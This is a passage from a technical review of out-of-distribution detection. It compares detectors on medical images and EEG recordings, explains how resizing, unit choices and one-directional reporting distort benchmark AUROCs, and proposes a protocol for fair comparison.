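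| LAG, retina | 0.413 | 0.790 | 0.412 | 0.724 | 0.856 | 0.805 |
| ISIC2018, skin | 0.512 | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.684 | 0.717 |
| Camelyon16, tissue slides | 0.521 | 0.368 | 0.437 | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.732 |
| Average | 0.548 | 0.690 | 0.515 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.785 |

On Brain Tumor, brightness beat AnoDDPM with either Gaussian noise or smoother simplex noise (0.672). Cai and colleagues counted darker images as abnormal on this dataset and brighter ones as abnormal on the others. This choice used some knowledge of the anomalies, and the Brain Tumor result may reflect a general difference between the healthy and diseased images more than the tumours themselves. Brightness is a useful check but not a general detector, because it scored close to chance or below on the five datasets other than brain MRI.

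An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.368 on Camelyon16, which means it usually restored slides with cancer more accurately than healthy ones. AutoDDPM did best on that dataset. Cai and colleagues suggest that cancer in these slides shows mainly in the shape and structure of the cells, so a model has to restore fine detail well before its errors can indicate cancer.

They also found that weak baselines had made progress in the field look greater than it was. On OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, an earlier paper reported 0.830 for an autoencoder, while their simple autoencoder reached 0.964. On Hyper-Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, their autoencoder reached 0.995 and scored higher than most of the specialised methods they list.

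### What OpenMIBOOD adds

OpenMIBOOD covers more kinds of shift than the 2020 benchmark, but none of its 24 methods uses a generative model of images. The closest are the Mahalanobis scores, which resemble likelihood on pretrained features. *MedIAnomaly* (journal version 2025) includes generative models, but it uses them for reconstruction and doesn't test raw likelihood, typicality or DoSE.

Gutbrod and colleagues trained classifiers on tissue slides, frames from gallbladder operations and brain MRI. The table compares four of their scores, one of which combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network.

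| ID images | OOD images | Mahalanobis, all layers | Residual | KNN | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Other scanners | 0.992 | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.534 |
| Tissue slides | Other cancers, often with other scanners | 0.918 | 0.658 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| Tissue slides | Other medical uses | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.902 | 0.809 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the image | 0.651 | 0.571 | 0.341 | 0.320 |
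| Gallbladder surgery | Other instruments or operations | 0.971 | 0.770 | 0.554 | 0.502 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | 0.985 | 0.573 | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI setting | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.370 |
| Brain MRI | Stroke, tumours, CT scans | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.535 |
| Brain MRI | Heart and abdomen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.785 |

The all-layer score has an advantage because Gutbrod and colleagues chose its layer weights using both ID and OOD images. It also seems to respond mostly to changes in appearance. It almost perfectly separated one set of slides that differed in cancer type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on the test closest to an unseen condition, a set of slides from the same scanner and institution where only the cancer type had changed.

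Unrelated images can also be hard to detect. KNN and classifier confidence both fell well below chance when the OOD images showed bowel polyps or eye surgery. In another test, when the classifier labeled frames from robotic surgery on pigs as "grasper", its confidence averaged 94%, compared with 79% when it gave familiar frames that label. So a classifier's confidence, like a generative model's likelihood, can be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

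### A test on brain recordings

The clearest medical test of likelihood and its corrections uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through scalp electrodes. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (August 2026), Bomatter and Gouk trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments of recordings from more than 2,300 people in a hospital collection. They then altered test recordings to mimic accidental errors, such as using the wrong filter or swapping electrodes. The table includes Signal in the Noise (SITN), an earlier method by the same researchers.

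| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.511 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz filtered out | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 | 0.499 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 | 0.514 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.383 |
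| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 | 0.549 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.517 |

The inversion is as severe on these recordings as on any image pair. Removing high frequencies smooths the signal, and the smoothed recordings nearly always got higher likelihood than the originals. Completely flat recordings got the highest likelihood. Typicality and DoSE corrected the strong inversions but were close to chance on mild filtering and swapped channels. Likelihood did slightly better than typicality when the alteration made recordings less likely, because a one-sided test is stronger when its direction is right.

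Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether detection prevents wrong diagnoses. Their classifier correctly labelled 80.5% of ordinary segments as normal or abnormal, but only 67.5% when half the segments had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting segments with SITN, at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 1%, restored accuracy to 80.7% on the 49.5% of segments that remained. All these alterations are errors in preparing the data, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the scores would detect an unseen neurological condition.

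### Results by type of shift

The table gives AUROCs, except for the 2020 benchmark, which measured accuracy. The last row covers disease in general because its models were trained only on normal images.

| Type of shift | Test | Generative detectors | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Brain MRI→CT and MRI of other body parts (Pinaya and colleagues) | Likelihood 1.0 | – |
| Unrelated | Brain MRI→heart and abdomen MRI (Gutbrod and colleagues) | – | KNN 1.000, confidence 0.785 |
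| Unrelated | Chest X-rays→other body parts (Wollek and colleagues) | – | Trained with OOD images 0.999, Mahalanobis 0.982 |
| Wrongly prepared | EEG without frequencies above 15 Hz (Bomatter and Gouk) | Likelihood 0.016, typicality 0.975, DoSE 0.974 | Confidence 0.511 |
| Wrongly prepared | EEG with two channels swapped (Bomatter and Gouk) | Likelihood 0.607, typicality 0.521, DoSE 0.543 | Confidence 0.549 |
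| Wrongly prepared | Tissue slides from other scanners (Gutbrod and colleagues) | – | All-layer Mahalanobis 0.992, KNN 0.580 |
| Unseen condition | Four chest conditions (Cao and colleagues) | Not significantly above chance | Not significantly above chance |
| Unseen condition | Fractures in chest X-rays (Berger and colleagues) | – | ODIN 0.841, Mahalanobis 0.580 |
| Any disease | Seven datasets (Cai and colleagues) | Autoencoder 0.368–0.859, AutoDDPM 0.694–0.927 | ImageNet features 0.674–0.972 |

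## How far the benchmark comparisons can be trusted

An AUROC on a dataset pair measures how well a score separates two sets of image files. The files may differ in ways unrelated to what they show, and a detector can get a high AUROC by picking up one of those differences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, which introduced DiffPath, reports AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.502 for the same detector on CIFAR-10→CelebA, with only the resizing of the images changed.

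### How resizing gives the answer away

The diffusion model in this experiment was trained on ImageNet and takes 64×64 images, so CIFAR-10's 32×32 images had to be enlarged and CelebA's larger ones shrunk. Enlarging an image fills in new pixels from their neighbours, which blurs it. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, but in an enlarged CIFAR-10 image they are all computed from the original 3,072. With linear interpolation, the enlarged image's values therefore satisfy 9,216 fixed equations (apart from rounding) that a shrunken CelebA photograph does not. A program could tell the two datasets apart by checking those equations, without any information about faces or animals.

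Both tests enlarged CIFAR-10, although summaries of this result often describe a choice between enlarging the small images and shrinking the large ones. The corrected test first shrank CelebA to 32×32 and then enlarged both datasets, so both were equally blurred. The same correction lowered the AUROC on all seven pairs where only one dataset had been enlarged.

| Pair | Only one dataset blurred | Both blurred |
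|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10→Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| SVHN→Textures | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |

DiffPath's average over 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850. That puts it slightly behind the inpainting method LMD, which averaged 0.865 in the same comparison, whereas the earlier figure would have put it well ahead.

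Shrinking images can leave traces that a detector picks up. In a near-OOD test by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath scored 0.993 on CIFAR-10→Tiny ImageNet and 0.995 on CIFAR-100→Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.554 and 0.475 between the two CIFAR datasets. They attribute the high scores to DiffPath's statistics being particularly effective for that shift. But Tiny ImageNet's originals are 64×64 and have to be shrunk to match CIFAR, so DiffPath could be detecting the effects of the resizing filter. Repeating the test with several filters would help show whether it is.

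### One method, several scores

The table compares published AUROCs for CIFAR-10→SVHN.

| Method | Original result | DiffPath paper (2024) | Bomatter and colleagues (2026) | Javid and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood, diffusion or flow matching | – | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.332 | 0.760 |
| Complexity correction | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.782 | 0.540 |
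| DoSE | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.802 | 0.752 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.390 | – | 0.944 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | – | – | 0.729 |

These gaps are too large to come from chance in the selection of test images. Bomatter and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.777 to 0.787 for the complexity correction, but the four published values span 0.41. The 2024 figures for WAIC and DoSE are quoted from Morningstar and colleagues, so they aren't separate measurements.

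The type of model can't fully explain the spread in WAIC's results, because 1.000, 0.143 and 0.760 all come from Glow.

The unit of measurement could matter more, because WAIC subtracts a variance from an average. Glow's average log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,289 nats per image. If the score uses nats per image, a standard deviation of 48 nats between models on SVHN, and none on CIFAR-10, would cancel the gap. The same standard deviation is only 0.023 bits per dimension, and its square, 0.0005, is far too small to offset a gap of 1.075. Two groups with identical models could therefore get opposite results by using different units.

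DDPM-OOD probably scored low in the 2024 comparison because LPIPS contributed little or nothing to the re-run. On all six pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, the re-run's scores are within 0.06 of those Graham and colleagues got from squared error alone at one noise level.

DiffPath's results also changed when others ran it. With a diffusion model trained on CelebA, it scored 0.979 on SVHN→CelebA in the original paper and 0.328 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues, who used a different CelebA model. Both models were trained on CelebA, so that alone can't explain the low score. The choice of statistics may explain part of the difference, since a simpler version of DiffPath scored 0.690 in the original paper.

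### What the reverse direction reveals

Suppose a score ignores the training data, as file size does. If a random SVHN image scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image with probability 0.9, the AUROC is 0.9 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.1 on SVHN→CIFAR-10. For any such score, the two AUROCs add up to 1. A sum well above 1 means that the detector's scores depend on which dataset is in-distribution.

This is a simple way to check the complexity correction, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. Each cell shows the AUROC for the pair as written, then for the reversed pair.

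| Pair | DiffPath paper | Bomatter and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.921 / 0.080 | 0.782 / 0.729 | 0.540 / 0.625 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.516 / 0.485 | 0.615 / 0.224 | 0.583 / 0.510 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 0.028 / 0.972 | 0.884 / 0.077 | 0.625 / 0.755 |

The sums in the first column are 1.001, 1.001 and 1.000, so the score in that experiment ranked images almost identically whatever the model had been trained on, most likely because the compressed size outweighed the likelihood. Javid and colleagues seem to have had the opposite problem, since subtracting the compressed size barely changed their results. Measuring the two terms in different units would explain both cases.

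Bomatter and colleagues say they expressed both terms in bits per dimension, as the method requires. Their 0.782 is also close to the 0.754 that Schirrmeister and colleagues measured using Glow, PNG and held-out images. The original 0.950 came from a stronger compressor and from in-distribution images that the model had trained on. The best estimate for the PNG version on CIFAR-10→SVHN is therefore between 0.75 and 0.80.

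An untrained network gives the same kind of result. In the DiffPath paper, a network with random weights averaged 0.501 over 12 pairs, but it scored 0.665 on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and 0.338 in reverse, so 0.5 is not always the right baseline for a single direction.

EigenScore reaches an AUROC of 0.880 when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the out-of-distribution set, but only 0.642 when the datasets are swapped. If the score didn't depend on the training data, the two AUROCs would sum to 1. They sum to 1.522, so the training data clearly matter. But reporting only the higher figure makes the method look better at separating these datasets than it is, since the average of the two directions is 0.761.

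Part of the difference probably comes from the ID data. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a model trained on it learns a wider range of images and is less likely to score a new photograph as unusual. Tests by Javid and colleagues support this. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD dataset in both cases, EigenScore fell from 0.899 to 0.755 when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. A detector that works for ten classes may therefore work much less well for a hundred.

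### How pairs and settings favour a method

CIFAR-10→SVHN became a standard test because likelihood fails on it so badly. It is a poor test of a correction, however, because any score that favours complex images will do well. The nearly fixed ranking described above reached 0.921, slightly more than DiffPath's 0.910. The DiffPath paper lists four earlier methods with results only for CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, so readers can't check whether those methods would also work in the reverse direction.

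Averages over many pairs can hide a failure as well. Raw diffusion likelihood averages 0.689 over the 12 pairs in that paper, but it scores at least 0.983 on the four pairs with SVHN as the ID dataset and averages only 0.539 on the other eight.

Some pairs are also very easy to separate. Just and Ghosal found a linear boundary between MNIST and FashionMNIST. A linear rule with 784 weights can usually separate up to about 1,570 images even if their labels are random, so separating tens of thousands requires a real difference between the datasets. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a linear rule misclassified about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 15% of the SVHN images. Their three-unit network did much better, using only 30 of the 3,072 principal components.

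These classifiers were trained on both datasets, whereas an OOD detector is trained on only one, so we shouldn't expect a detector to succeed just because they did. But because very simple pixel differences are enough to separate the two datasets, success on the pair is weak evidence that a detector recognises content.

Tuning on OOD data can help more than a new method does. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this with the Mahalanobis score on four classifiers trained on ImageNet. They selected the feature directions that best separated the ID images from a given OOD dataset, which raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But with one classifier, directions selected for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others.

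The choice of training data for DiffPath's single diffusion model raises the same concern. Of the four candidates, the one trained on CelebA had the highest average, 0.931, but its lead came from pairs that included CelebA. On CIFAR-10→CelebA it scored 0.897, while the models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet scored between 0.482 and 0.502. On the six pairs without CelebA, it averaged 0.883, slightly below the CIFAR-10 model's 0.888.

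### What AUROC hides

Benchmarks often use similar numbers of ID and OOD images, but OOD inputs may be rare in practice. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs with a 10% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 inputs it raises 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, about 90% would be correct.

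If ID and OOD scores follow Gaussians with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than most results on the harder pairs. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of ID inputs, about 42% of its alarms would be correct, but it would catch only 73% of OOD inputs. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95% of OOD inputs with half of its alarms correct.

Real scores may not be Gaussian, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at a strict threshold. In the CIFAR-10→SVHN test by Bomatter and colleagues, 72% of the images came from SVHN, so a random 150 would have included about 108 SVHN images. DoSE's 150 highest-scoring images were mostly from CIFAR-10, so at that threshold it did worse than random selection.

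### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and benchmarks won't fix OOD detection, because the standard methods don't test whether an input came from a different distribution, which is what their users want to know. Most of their argument concerns classifiers, where feature-based scores test whether an image's features are far from the training features and confidence-based scores test whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

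In one experiment, a classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs were used as the OOD images. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score reached only 0.537. Confidence also fails on in-distribution images. ImageNet photographs that show several objects have more than one reasonable label, so a classifier gives them low confidence.

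A generative model doesn't depend on class labels, but Li and colleagues object that it supplies only one half of the density ratio that determines how likely an input is to be OOD. In their one-dimensional example, ID data come from $N(0,1)$, OOD data come from $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$. Setting $\mu=0$ fits the ID data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving $\mu$ far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the likelihood then falls as the input increases. They found the same pattern in ImageNet features, where making a Gaussian model fit worse steadily improved detection.

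In the one-dimensional example, moving $\mu$ to the left helps only because the OOD data lie on the right. If they came from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the shifted model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where OOD data will appear therefore has good reason to prefer the accurate model. Better fit can also accompany better detection, as Ding and colleagues found with diffusion models of DINOv2 features.

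Li and colleagues also claim too much when they estimate the best result that any feature-based method could achieve. They trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and call its remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear method can do better. For the two Gaussians of the entropy example, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, while distance from the centre separates them almost perfectly.

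Calibrating a detector on held-out ID images also gives a reliable estimate of how often an ID image would score as high as a given input. As Li and colleagues point out, this estimate does not measure the share of OOD images the detector will catch. A benchmark can measure that share only for the kinds of OOD data it includes.

They also recommend deciding first whether a system should reject a changed input or handle it correctly. A hospital may want its classifier to handle images from a new scanner rather than reject them. The two aims can conflict. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about outliers improved detection on most of their tests with new content, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

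### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison that avoids these problems would follow these steps:

1. Decide which inputs the detector should reject, and test changes of content separately from changes of appearance. Include mild and severe versions of each kind of image damage.
2. Reduce all images to the lowest original resolution with the same filter, then apply any later enlargement to every dataset. Publish the prepared files.
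3. Run simple baselines on those files, including compressed size, average brightness, a single Gaussian and an untrained network. A pair that one of them separates is weak evidence for anything more elaborate.
4. Apply every score to the same trained models where possible, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Reproduce each method's original result before testing it on new data. State the units, the compressor and the average bits per dimension, so that others can find the cause of a discrepancy.
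6. Test every pair in both directions, and report each result as well as their average.
7. Choose all settings from ID data. If a method needs OOD examples, take them from datasets that are absent from the test, and list its results separately.
8. Set the threshold on held-out ID images, then report the false-alarm rate and the share of OOD images caught alongside the AUROC. Give the share of alarms that would be right if 1 input in 100, or 1 in 1,000, were OOD.

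The computing time is manageable for small images. Bomatter and colleagues took about 20 hours to train a flow-matching model on one graphics processor, and about six minutes to compute the likelihoods of 1,000 images. At that rate, training five models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA would take about 400 hours, and scoring all four test sets with every model would take about 130 more.
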